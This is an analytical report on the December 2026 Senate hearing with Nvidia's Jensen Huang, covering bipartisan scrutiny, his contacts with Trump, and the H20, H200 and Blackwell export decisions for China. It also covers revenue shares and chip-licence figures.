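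Middleton's claim is defensible if it covers only the most advanced chips. The H20 was a weakened product and the H200 belonged to an older generation, so neither approval gave China access to Nvidia's best chips. But the administration did change its policy on weaker chips. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 to China. It then allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and by the end of the year it had approved the stronger H200. The Democrats' complaint is largely about those changes. Middleton's remark about shell companies is about smuggling, which no one in the administration says they support.

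On the evening of the hearing, Trump mocked some of the senators and defended Huang in two posts on Truth Social, his social media platform. He wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Crashes Out After Senators Grill Jensen Huang* (2026), and that if it found "nothing important", Huang must be allowed to get on with his work. He also called Huang the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry, a reference to the most famous hitter in baseball.

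Trump was milder on Fox News the next day, 4 December. He said that both parties had been rough on Huang, "and he deserved it perhaps", but that he had seen nothing criminal in the testimony, judging largely from the hearing and some additional information. He again spoke of Huang's value to the country, saying that America had to give its "brilliant people" some protection because it had so few. He had made a similar case in two calls to Huang in November, during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia.

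Trump's defence is mostly that Huang is useful. That could explain why a president would help him without being paid to. But Huang could be irreplaceable at Nvidia and still have received improper favours. His talent also has no bearing on whether selling H200s to China was wise.

The Justice Department addressed guilt more directly. In the week of the hearing, an official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. On 6 December Todd Blanche, the attorney general and formerly Trump's personal defence lawyer, told ABC's *This Week* that there was "absolutely" no evidence that either had committed a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He said the department was looking at Nvidia "because of who they are" (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*, 2026).

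Trump has gone further than Attorney General Blanche and said that Huang was "exonerated". Blanche was describing what the department had found so far. He said that anybody at Nvidia found to have committed a crime would be charged, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower", according to Ma (2026), in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*.

The strength of the "no evidence" claim depends on how thoroughly officials looked. The Justice Department did not formally investigate Huang before Trump pushed for his return, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), which cited unnamed sources. Blanche relied on inquiries into two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer. Nvidia was not a target of either inquiry, though it supplied documents and interviews. Those inquiries produced no evidence that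 Huang had knowingly passed sensitive technology to China or acted as a Chinese agent.

That finding helps Huang somewhat, because investigators who spent months on Megaspeed might well have found signs if he was involved in a smuggling scheme. It does much less to rebut the charge that Nvidia's money bought chip policy. An inquiry into where a customer's servers went would have little reason to examine a donation to the White House ballroom or a phone call with the president. To examine those, the Justice Department would have to investigate the president, who appointed its leader.

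### The missing messages

Huang's records could have helped settle the matter, but he routinely deletes his messages and does not recall whether he deleted those with Trump and Lutnick. When House investigators asked whether a system deleted his texts automatically, he acknowledged that he had changed the settings for some of them.

If those messages are gone, investigators cannot compare what Huang now says about the relationship with what he wrote at the time. The most important messages would be those sent between October 2025, when Nvidia first committed money to the ballroom, and 8 December, when Trump announced the H200 decision. They might show who raised the subject of chips, whether anybody mentioned the gift alongside it, or what Lutnick had promised to do. They might equally show only routine scheduling, which would help Huang.

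The loss also means that Huang's denials about China depend on his word, because investigators have no messages from his phone to check his statement that he never told Alice Huang about his talks with Trump. His credibility has suffered somewhat. He answered "I don't know" or "I don't recall" 260 times in the interview, by ABC News's count, and at one point an investigator asked whether he had a memory disorder. "I don't believe so," Huang said, according to Raw Story. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" to his role in national security, though most of the lapses they listed concerned Megaspeed and Alice Huang, not Trump.

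None of this proves a bargain. Huang described a general habit of deleting texts, which would remove harmless ones along with any that matter. Executives have ordinary reasons to do this, such as protecting business secrets if a phone is lost or hacked. Huang also said he rarely texted Trump and that they mostly talked by phone, so there would be no transcript of most of their conversations even if both men kept every text.

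That assessment could change if Huang deleted texts in November, after the House had asked him to testify. Those deletions would be much harder to explain than habitual ones in January 2026, from which investigators could infer very little.

Investigators can also check phone companies' records, which can show when Huang and Trump spoke and for how long. That would test Huang's statement that they spoke a "handful of times". He testified that Teter, the general counsel, handled Nvidia's dealings with government bodies, so the company's files may contain emails about the H200 licence that Huang never wrote or saw. Every message Huang exchanged with Lutnick was also on Lutnick's phone. Federal law requires officials to preserve messages about government business, and senators can ask Lutnick on 17 December whether he kept his.

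## What Republican senators asked, and why the scrutiny crossed party lines

Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, asked at the start of the hearing for a subpoena to compel Lutnick to appear. He got it at the end, after an argument with a fellow Republican. Other Republicans questioned Huang as aggressively as the Democrats did about smuggling, his affair and his wish to sell chips to China, but they said much less about Trump. When they touched on the president's role, they were usually asking about Nvidia's board or the Commerce Department.

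### What Republicans asked at the hearing

Scott warned Huang in his opening statement that "profit will never come before patriotism". He asked whether the country could trust "supposedly American companies" with its most sensitive technology without watching them constantly, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. He said Huang could be part of "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew".

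Scott did not name Trump, but he said he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are", and the president was the most prominent of those others. Mollman's *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return* reports that Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, had defended Huang's return by saying, "We have to protect our geniuses." But some technology leaders had also called Huang irreplaceable, so Scott may have meant them.

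His order to preserve records covered anything related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential you may deem them to be". Read broadly, that includes Nvidia's sales files and the board's exchanges with the White House about Huang's return. The order makes any new deletions much harder to excuse, though it can't recover messages that Huang has already deleted.

Katie Britt of Alabama called Huang's case for selling older chips abroad "totally unacceptable" and asked him why he wanted to sell any to China when he accepted that Beijing threatened American security. According to Mollman and Feldman, she suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Huang replied that he was taking steps to address her concerns. When she asked how Nvidia kept its chips away from companies affiliated with restricted customers, he said it was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed.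 Nvidia had learned of some of these firms from recent press reports.

Britt left Trump out of her criticism, though it applies to him at least as much as to Huang. If selling older chips is unacceptable, Trump, who approved the H200, was best placed to stop it.

Pete Ricketts of Nebraska attacked Huang's honesty. When he asked whether Huang had misled Nvidia's board, Huang said that he "did not volunteer my affairs" to the directors and that they had not asked him directly until recently. "I don't believe a single word that you say," Ricketts told him. Ricketts wanted the committee to subpoena the directors about what they had known of Huang's relationships and about the circumstances of his departure and return. Directors who answered fully would have to discuss Trump, who had pressed them to reinstate Huang.

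John Kennedy of Louisiana drew laughs with his questions. He pressed Huang about the affair with Alice Huang, according to Raw Story's *'Absolutely bodied him'* (2026). Gilmour (2026), in *‘What Theater!’ GOP Senator’s ‘Absolutely Brutal’ Grilling of Jensen Huang*, described "a barrage of one-liners". Kennedy also asked whether Huang thought Elvis was still alive, a question that made the headline of Lindsay's (2026) report, *Jensen Huang Hearing Stifles Laughter During Sen. Kennedy’s No-Holds-Barred Grilling*. His jokes targeted Huang, not the president. But in November, Blehar (2026) wrote in *John Kennedy Makes It Clear* that the senator was holding both Huang and the Trump administration accountable.

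Tillis was kinder to Huang, spending the first half of his six minutes praising him. He then made what Decoding Fox News called a "confusing" statement about Nvidia's board. Huang barely spoke. Tillis was more interested in Lutnick, who had backed out of an appearance expected on 10 December, then agreed to come on the 17th. Lutnick faces accusations that he ignored warnings about chips reaching China, and has called a CBS News report about his department "fake news".

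The argument over the subpoena ended the hearing, as Leeman (2026) describes in *Thom Tillis and Bernie Moreno Duke It Out During Hearing*. Tillis wanted to let Scott act without consulting Warren again if Lutnick didn't turn up. Bernie Moreno of Ohio objected that the paper Tillis had handed round didn't mention that condition and ordered Lutnick to attend a hearing he had already agreed to attend. Moreno also hinted that Tillis was acting on a personal grievance. Tillis answered that he would have done the same to Huang if Huang had cancelled on the House.

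Moreno said he would support holding Lutnick in contempt if Lutnick didn't appear, so the two men disagreed more about procedure than about whether Lutnick had to answer questions. The motion passed on a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. That made it easier for Republicans to support subpoenaing a member of Trump's cabinet.

Moreno was tough on Huang. Before the hearing, he said Huang should speak plainly about what he had known and when, and could leave the room a hero or a villain, according to TMZ's *Sen. Bernie Moreno Says Jensen Huang Can Emerge From Scandal* (2026). He brought up Purdue Pharma, the drug company whose owners were seen as an American success story before the opioid crisis. He added that some Americans were right to worry that AI could be a monster Nvidia had unleashed.

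### Whether both parties asked about Trump

Senators from both parties questioned Huang sharply, but Republicans asked less about his relationship with Trump than PBS News suggested. It reported that senators from both parties grilled him about chip diversion, national security and that relationship.

None of the six Republicans above asked Huang directly about Trump in the exchanges that reporters described. Ricketts came closest when he demanded testimony about the reinstatement. Tillis focused on Trump's commerce secretary, and Scott's remark about indispensable people may have been a dig at the president. Britt, Kennedy and Moreno did not bring up Trump. Van Hollen, by contrast, began by telling Huang he wanted "to start with your relationship with President Trump", and Warnock asked about the ballroom.

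The count is incomplete because, for the first two hours of the hearing, Decoding Fox News left out senators who let Huang talk at length. Another Republican on the committee might have raised Trump in a gentler exchange that drew little attention. But a Republican who publicly confronted Huang about Trump would have made news, so it is unlikely that many did.

### Republicans who challenged Trump's intervention

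Several Republicans were blunter outside the hearing. Most of them posted on X on 23 November, the day the board reinstated Huang.

Senator John Cornyn of Texas questioned the board's assurance that Huang posed no security risk, writing, "No national security risk? Based on what?" He also asked whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, a warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him. According to PBS News, Huang says he never received one about Alice Huang.

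If that's right, Cornyn next asked why not. The answer may not involve only Trump's officials, because US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, when Biden was president.

Senator John Curtis of Utah asked which officials had spoken to the board and what they had told it. He pointed out that the directors had said only a week earlier that they did not intend to bring Huang back, and that their own investigation was still under way. "I'd like to know what changed," he wrote. Trump had already given part of the answer publicly, telling CNBC that he persuaded the directors himself. The evidence behind the officials' assurances is still not public.

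Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska went further than either senator, calling the administration's wish to save Huang "inexplicable" and saying Nvidia should have moved on without him. He also stated as fact that a Chinese spy had compromised Huang, though no public evidence establishes this. Neither Jensen Huang nor the Chinese government accepts that Alice Huang was a spy.

Bacon then asked who had approved the sale of high-end chips to China, and demanded "sunlight on who is responsible". Trump had approved the sale of at least the H200. Bacon may have wanted to know which officials had advised the president, or he may have preferred not to name him.

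Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan disputed Trump on one point. Trump had told reporters on 16 November that he didn't know whether Alice Huang was a spy. "Ummm… she was, and is, a spy," Huizenga wrote. He offered no more public proof than Bacon had, and he did not say that Huang should go.

Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, who sits on the Banking Committee, made the most developed argument against the reinstatement. He said Nvidia's board had accepted the legal and reputational risks of taking Huang back, but the security risk fell on the armed forces and the public. He thought the possibility of extortion was reason enough not to rehire Huang, Mollman (2026) reported in *GOP senator set to grill Nvidia CEO*. Cramer's point about security holds even if Huang never did anything for China, because directors answer to shareholders and have no duty to weigh dangers to everybody else.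 His point about extortion is weaker, because the affair is now public and nobody can threaten to reveal it. Somebody could still use other secrets to extort Huang, but Cramer named none.

### Republicans who took Huang's side

Huang's most prominent defender in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas. After the hearing, Cruz called Huang a "brilliant guy", according to Political Wire's *Ted Cruz Defends Jensen Huang* (2026), which quoted a report in The Hill. He said everyone attacking Huang claimed to be a China hawk, but "crippling Nvidia is not standing up to China". He sees Nvidia as one of the reasons America is winning.

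Like Britt and Ricketts, Cruz wants an American lead over China, and he is right that damaging Nvidia could shrink that lead. But limits on sales to China wouldn't necessarily cripple the company. In December 2025 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that Nvidia was not selling any chips in China, and it was thriving. Senators could also accept Cruz's argument and still ask where the chips went.

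Democrats also accused House Republicans of protecting Huang. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on 30 November that they were doing everything they could "to bury this scandal". He said their closed-door interview compared poorly with the Senate's public hearing. Politico had just reported that the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee would not take part in the questioning. A Republican spokesperson for that committee said the arrangement made the best use of limited time and that the committee had asked for information in a classified setting.

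Jeffries's charge looks weaker now that the Republican chairmen have published Huang's transcript, which gave Democrats much of their best evidence about the ballroom gift.

### The GAIN AI Act and the defence bill

Republicans and Democrats were working together to restrict Nvidia's sales before Megaspeed was widely known. In 2025, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act with Warren's support. The bill would have required companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first and had no American orders waiting.

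The Act's effect would have depended on the supply of chips. A company with plenty could fill every American order and still export, but in a shortage an American customer is nearly always waiting, so a rule that puts American orders first comes close to an export ban. Nvidia said in 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the Act addressed a problem that did not exist. Van Hollen revived the dispute at the hearing by asking why Megaspeed got chips that American firms wanted, though Megaspeed was a Singaporean buyer and the Act was aimed at countries such as China.

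The Senate put the measure into its version of the NDAA, the annual defence bill, in October 2025. Lawmakers add unrelated proposals to the bill because Congress passes it every year, so a provision in the final text is very likely to become law.

Brown reported that on 3 December 2025, the day Huang met with Trump and with Republicans on the Banking Committee, Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first". The GAIN AI Act, which Warren says he was lobbying to kill, is based on a similar principle. Huang could want Americans served first and still object to a law that requires sellers to prove it for every licence, but the difference between the preference and the legal requirement matters a good deal to a company that hopes to sell in China.

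Most of the Republicans who attended wouldn't discuss what was said. Rounds called it "a very healthy discussion" and said Nvidia understood that export controls mattered for security. Kennedy, who skipped the meeting, told reporters that Huang wasn't an "objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, because he had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wanted more.

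The final defence bill left out the GAIN AI Act. Huang's lobbying may well have helped keep it out, but the timing alone can't show that a single round of meetings decided the outcome. Republicans controlled both chambers, and their negotiators agreed to drop the measure even though a Republican had written it and the Senate had passed it. Suspicion of China was common in both parties, but not strong enough to save the provision.

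Huang stayed on good terms with some Republican senators. In July 2026, a month after declining to testify, he went to a private dinner with a group of them. That day, Warren asked in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026) whether he had been lobbying senators against bipartisan bills to keep chips from China's military.

By December the argument had returned to the defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass before the end of the year. Scott used part of his time with Huang to promote export-control legislation from Banks, Ricketts and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania. He said it should be part of the defence bill and hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting it, according to Decoding Fox News. Warren said she was working to pass such restrictions that year, and Jeffries also wanted tougher chip limits in the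 bill.

Scott named the senators without describing their bills. Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced an earlier bill, the SAFE Chips Act, in December 2025. It would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing chips for China more advanced than those it then allowed. Four days later, Trump announced the H200 approval, which the bill would have blocked if it had already been law.

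### Why Republicans and Democrats converged

These bills are the best evidence that the agreement between the parties came from a shared view of China, not from the scandal. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Huizenga were worried about where the chips were going long before the spy story emerged. In May 2025 they had also introduced versions of another proposal, the Chip Security Act, to make exported AI chips carry a means of checking their location. In November 2026 Cotton called the affair "just the tip of the iceberg".

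But Republicans' settled view of China can't explain why they waited until the December 2026 hearing to confront Huang in public, so something else must have happened first. They held much the same view in December 2025, when most of those on the committee were content to hear him out in private, and in July 2026, when some had dinner with him.

The scrutiny crossed party lines partly because Huang had changed his position on smuggling. He had long played the problem down, arguing that AI systems are so big that they would be hard to move unnoticed. Four days before the hearing, Ricketts told Fox News that Huang had "no credibility" because he had been among those saying there was no smuggling problem. Bloomberg had just reported that companies at a Shanghai data-centre site linked to Alice Huang had obtained Blackwell technology, but did not establish how the equipment got there.

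Huang's admission at the hearing embarrassed Republicans who had accepted his assurances. If Nvidia's chips could reach China through Singapore, the company's promises about its lawful sales mattered less. Anger over smuggling also suited both parties, since nobody had to defend the practice.

Huang's reinstatement added a different grievance, because the board relied on what officials told it while its own inquiry was unfinished, and members of Congress could not see the evidence. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). This grievance explains Cornyn's and Curtis's questioning better than concerns about chips do, because their first questions were about what the government knew and had said. The reinstatement can't have started the Senate inquiry, though, because Scott had announced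 Huang's appearance five days before the board took him back.

The defence bill gave some senators, including Scott, Ricketts and Warren, a practical reason to press Huang in early December. The bill had to pass within weeks, and a dramatic hearing could help them add chip rules to it. The deadline does less to explain Kennedy, who had distrusted Huang's advice for at least a year and spent his time on the affair.

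Elections are probably the weakest explanation for the scrutiny from both parties. The hearing came a month after the midterms, so the senators weren't about to face voters. Criticising a very rich technology executive is also fairly safe in either party, and Moreno's remark about a monster suggests that Republicans have noticed public unease about AI.

Electoral safety may help explain which Republicans were willing to oppose Trump. Tillis and Bacon had both announced in 2025 that they would not run again, and Curtis and Cramer had won six-year terms in 2024. Politicians in either position have less to fear from a challenger backed by the president. Scott, Britt and Kennedy, whose seats come up in 2028, did not mention Trump in their criticism at the hearing. But Moreno also won a six-year term in 2024 and did not criticize Trump, and the group is too small to prove anything about motives.

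### Where the parties part

Republicans such as Scott and Democrats accused Huang, in almost the same terms, of putting money before the country. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told him in the third hour of the hearing, "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high," according to a transcript by Decoding Fox News. Nvidia says it complied with export-control law.

Critics in the two parties disagree about the government's role. Warren and Van Hollen allege that donations and friendship bought Nvidia favourable treatment from Trump. Most Republican critics treat the matter as a security failure in which Huang was careless or dishonest and officials may have vouched for him too readily. Talking Points Memo wrote that lawmakers in both parties were clearly not convinced that the government's involvement in Huang's return was "above board". That describes the Democrats well, but Cornyn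 and Curtis expressed scepticism without alleging corruption when they asked what the assurances were based on.

Party loyalty is one likely reason for the difference. A Republican can, as Britt did, denounce Huang for wanting to sell chips to China without mentioning the president who let him. But concentrating on security is also defensible, because the evidence of smuggling and of Huang's secrecy towards his board is much firmer than the evidence that a donation changed an export rule.

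Democrats take control of the House in January, and Jeffries has promised to investigate Nvidia "aggressively". Gallego warned Huang that the Senate's leadership would change too, with "a lot more subpoena power". Republicans who want to know what officials told Nvidia's board could then learn this from an investigation that also covers the ballroom.

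## Whether Huang's access to Trump changed the export rules

Between April 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, approved the more powerful H200, and refused to approve Blackwell. Huang saw Trump shortly before most of the decisions that helped Nvidia. Democrats say his access and Nvidia's money produced those decisions, while Huang says he gave advice and the government decided. The dates and sworn testimony support a position between these two accounts. Huang got Trump to lower the price of the H200 approval, by his own account, and may well have sped up the H20 approval, but he did not get Blackwell approved.

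### The meetings and the decisions

The main contacts and decisions ran as follows.

| Date | Contact between Huang and Trump | Decision on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Meeting at the White House | – |
| April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago early in the month | On 9 April, officials tell Nvidia it needs a licence to ship the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | Both attend an investment forum in Riyadh | The administration scraps Biden's AI Diffusion Rule |
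| July 2025 | White House meeting on 10 July | On 14 July, Nvidia announces that officials have promised H20 licences |
| August 2025 | White House meeting on 6 August | On 11 August, Trump confirms a 15% revenue share on the H20 |
| October 2025 | – | On 30 October, Trump meets Xi and does not offer Blackwell |
| November 2025 | Joint appearance in Washington on 19 November | – |
| December 2025 | Meeting on 3 December | On 8 December, Trump approves the H200 for a 25% share |
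| January 2026 | – | BIS opens H200 sales to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | Huang joins Trump's trip to Beijing | BIS records of 11 May list approvals for about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips |
| November 2026 | Two calls while Huang is out of his job | On 16 November, BIS tightens the rules on overseas data centres; on 29 November, Trump rules out Blackwell |

The relationship was about two months old when Huang went to dinner at Mar-a-Lago. He had met Trump at the White House in January, eleven days after the inauguration (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*). At the dinner Huang argued against restricting the H20 chip, and on 9 April NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to do so. Nvidia said in a filing the following week that officials had told it on 9 April that it would need a licence to ship the chip to China.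 On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion.

This suggests that access to Trump was not enough to secure an export rule. If NPR was right, Huang won a reprieve, but it ended soon after the news report. The sequence of events does not show whether Trump considered Huang's argument and rejected it, or let officials go ahead with something they had planned for months.

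Huang then took his case to the public. At a trade fair in Taipei in May, he called export control "a failure" and said the H20 write-off was as big as many chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). But he praised the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure from Biden's last days that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, calling its removal "a great reversal of a wrong policy". On an earnings call later that month, he attacked the H20 restriction again but was careful not to mention Trump while doing so, according to Fortune (2025). He named the president only to praise his "bold vision". That left Trump free to drop the restriction without seeming to give in to a critic.

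Trump dropped the restriction on H20 sales to China in July. Huang met him at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licences. The New York Times reported that month on how Huang had persuaded Trump, with David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as an ally. Lutnick instead said the administration had included the H20 in its trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Both accounts could be true, since Trump may have been more willing to include the H20 in a deal after hearing that it was harmless.

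The August licences are harder to explain without Huang. Nvidia had been promised them three weeks earlier but still had none. Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing the licences two days later. The policy had already been announced and only the paperwork was missing, so it looks as though Nvidia resolved a delay at BIS by going to the president. The delay may also have had to do with money, because the 15% revenue share became public the same week.

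Huang's access to Trump did not win approval for Blackwell sales to China in October. Trump had said in August that he might allow a weakened version of the chip, and before he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October he told reporters that the chip might come up. Afterwards he said it had not. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that Huang had pushed for the sales, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers had persuaded Trump, on national security grounds, not to raise them.

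Huang and Trump appeared together at a Saudi investment forum on 19 November, and on 3 December they met and discussed export controls, as Brown reported. Five days later, Trump announced that he had approved H200 sales to China. His officials had already been discussing whether to allow the H200, according to the Taipei Times (2025), so the idea was not new when Huang met him. Huang may have persuaded an undecided president, or Trump may have nearly decided already. Huang said "We have no clue" when reporters asked him on the day of the meeting whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chips.

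The trip to Beijing in May 2026 came too late to explain much of the change in the export rules. The rule that let the H200 into China was by then four months old. BIS tables dated 11 May already list the licences approved since December, so whatever Jensen Huang and Trump discussed on the way can account for few of them. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Teter told the House that Jensen Huang met Alice Huang during the trip. Jensen Huang denies telling her about his talks with the president, and the reported meeting is a matter for the espionage inquiry.

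On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, the administration acted against Nvidia's interests when BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign of how the Huang saga was influencing policy. Trump was trying to get Huang his job back in those same days, but he could want Huang to run Nvidia and still accept a tighter rule on its customers.

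### How the revenue share works

When the administration allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China, it asked for a share of the revenue, which is 25% for the H200. If Nvidia sells $10 billion of H200s there, the government gets $2.5 billion and Nvidia keeps $7.5 billion, out of which it must pay for making the chips.

On $10 billion of sales, Trump's opening demand of 50% would have taken $5 billion, and Huang's offer of 15% would have taken $1.5 billion. By the account Huang gave the House, his conversation with the president saved Nvidia $2.5 billion of the $5 billion Trump first wanted. Nvidia could recover some of what it still pays by charging Chinese buyers more. "Of course, we would like it to be lower," Huang told lawmakers, according to Cameron.

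Collecting the money lawfully is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act forbids officials to charge a fee for considering an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration chose to tax the chips as they entered the United States. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but H200s bound for China pass through American customs because BIS requires independent testing in the US first. On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that included the H200, with exemptions for chips meant for use in America. This import duty replaced what Trump had called a cut of Nvidia's sales, and it would raise the $2.5 billion in the example only if the value declared at customs equals the price the Chinese customer pays.

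No such mechanism existed for the H20 in August 2025. The White House had announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of their revenue from China. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked Huang for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%. Most people assumed Nvidia would pay.

Teter told the House that Nvidia never paid the government 15% of its H20 revenue. In testimony that Gooding quotes, he said officials had made clear that they expected the money, and he told them Nvidia would not pay it "because there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He mentioned both the Act and the Constitution. Nvidia shipped a few H20s and kept all the proceeds. It told investors that it had sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is only about $7.5 million.

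Teter's testimony weakens one of the better arguments for the administration, that Trump drove a hard bargain and made Nvidia pay for its licences. Trump announced a price for the H20 licences, but Nvidia got them without paying it. Nvidia's refusal also shows that it could defy the White House on a point of law while Huang was on good terms with the president. The company suffered no visible penalty, and within months it had permission to sell a better chip.

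Teter and Huang described the talks over the percentage differently. Teter said the president "was casting around", asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and Huang explained the commercial effects of each. Huang says he proposed a figure himself, which would make him a party to the deal rather than just a source of information. Of the two men, only Huang was in the conversation. His account makes him look more influential than his lawyer's does, and it also fits what Trump said in public about the earlier haggling over the H20.

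In either version, the president settled the terms of a company's export permission by talking to its chief executive. BIS staff normally weigh such questions and can consult the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Huang called the demand unusual but said Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted, industry-wide rule, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, had objected to the whole idea in 2025, saying, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." He worried that a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve sales it should refuse.

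The evidence on these talks is also limited because the White House had contacted both witnesses' lawyers beforehand. A deputy White House counsel asked that Huang comment with "thoughtful consideration" of national security and foreign policy, Cameron reports, citing Politico. Huang's lawyer described this as guidance and said nobody had told him to withhold anything. Teter understood that his lawyers had received "an instruction relating to executive privilege", the president's right to keep some conversations secret. He hadn't read it, and he said it had not restricted his answers.

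### What Nvidia may sell to China in December 2026

Nvidia needs a licence from BIS to sell the H200 to a Chinese company. Until January 2026, BIS applied an effective presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets the security conditions listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the supply available to American customers, that an independent laboratory in the US has tested the chips, and that the Chinese buyer has procedures for screening who uses them. AMD's MI325X, a rival to the H200, is subject to the same policy.

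Nvidia helped work out how Chinese buyers would meet such conditions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Moolenaar and Mast said Teter's interview had revealed Nvidia "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions" for the H200, and they counted this among the reasons for further investigation. A seller normally wants its customer to get through a licence review. But these conditions exist to protect the United States from misuse by buyers like Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and rejects that description.

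Nvidia still cannot sell Blackwell chips to China. Trump seemed to soften on this in an interview with Fox News in Shenzhen in mid-November 2026, when he said he would allow sales "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would "have something else" by then. His term ends in January 2029, so the decision may not be his, as ChinaTechNews.com pointed out in *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). On 29 November, reporters asked whether China should have access to the chip now, and he said no, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). The two answers are compatible, because he refuses to allow sales of Blackwell while it is Nvidia's current product but expects to allow them once it is old.

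Congress may take some of these decisions away from Trump. Kommersant also reported that lawmakers were rushing to pass a bill that would bar shipments of any Nvidia chips, including the H200, to China for 18 months.

The rule of 16 November covers chips that stay outside China. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users of their computing power. Exporters face additional licensing requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS thinks carry a higher risk of diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which BIS can enforce immediately and revise later. The rule was in force by 19 November.

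### How many chips China has bought

Warren has said that nearly a million advanced chips were sold to China. The closest official figure is 879,868, the number of chips covered by licences that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. Mast published the licence records on 19 November, using a power that the Export Control Reform Act gives to committee chairmen. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in that law's history.

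These were approvals, which the tables mark "Approved, not shipped", and they include AMD's chips. EconoTimes lists four AMD approvals of 75,000 each, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the Chinese companies DiDi and Kuaishou. Subtracting those 300,000 leaves 579,868, which matches Cameron's figure of nearly 580,000 H200s for Nvidia. So Warren's number is much too high as a count of sales, but with generous rounding up it is roughly right as a count of the chips the administration was prepared to let both companies sell.

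Actual sales are less clear, but Nvidia has disclosed them for one quarter. Colette Kress, then standing in as chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Reuters had reported in late December 2025 that Nvidia was offering the H200 in China at about $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 90,000 chips, or about 15% of the number approved. Nvidia may have shipped some in earlier quarters, but it would have needed roughly ten more quarters like that one to reach a million.

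Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) confirms that the forecast includes no Chinese data-centre revenue. ChinaTechNews.com connects the halt to Beijing's restrictions on imports. Washington had allowed the sales, but China blocked them, much as it had with the H20.

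The Chinese sales were about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. A 25% share of them would have brought the government about $600 million. Huang told the House that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth around $100 billion a year, and Nvidia has so far earned a small fraction of that from the sales Trump approved.

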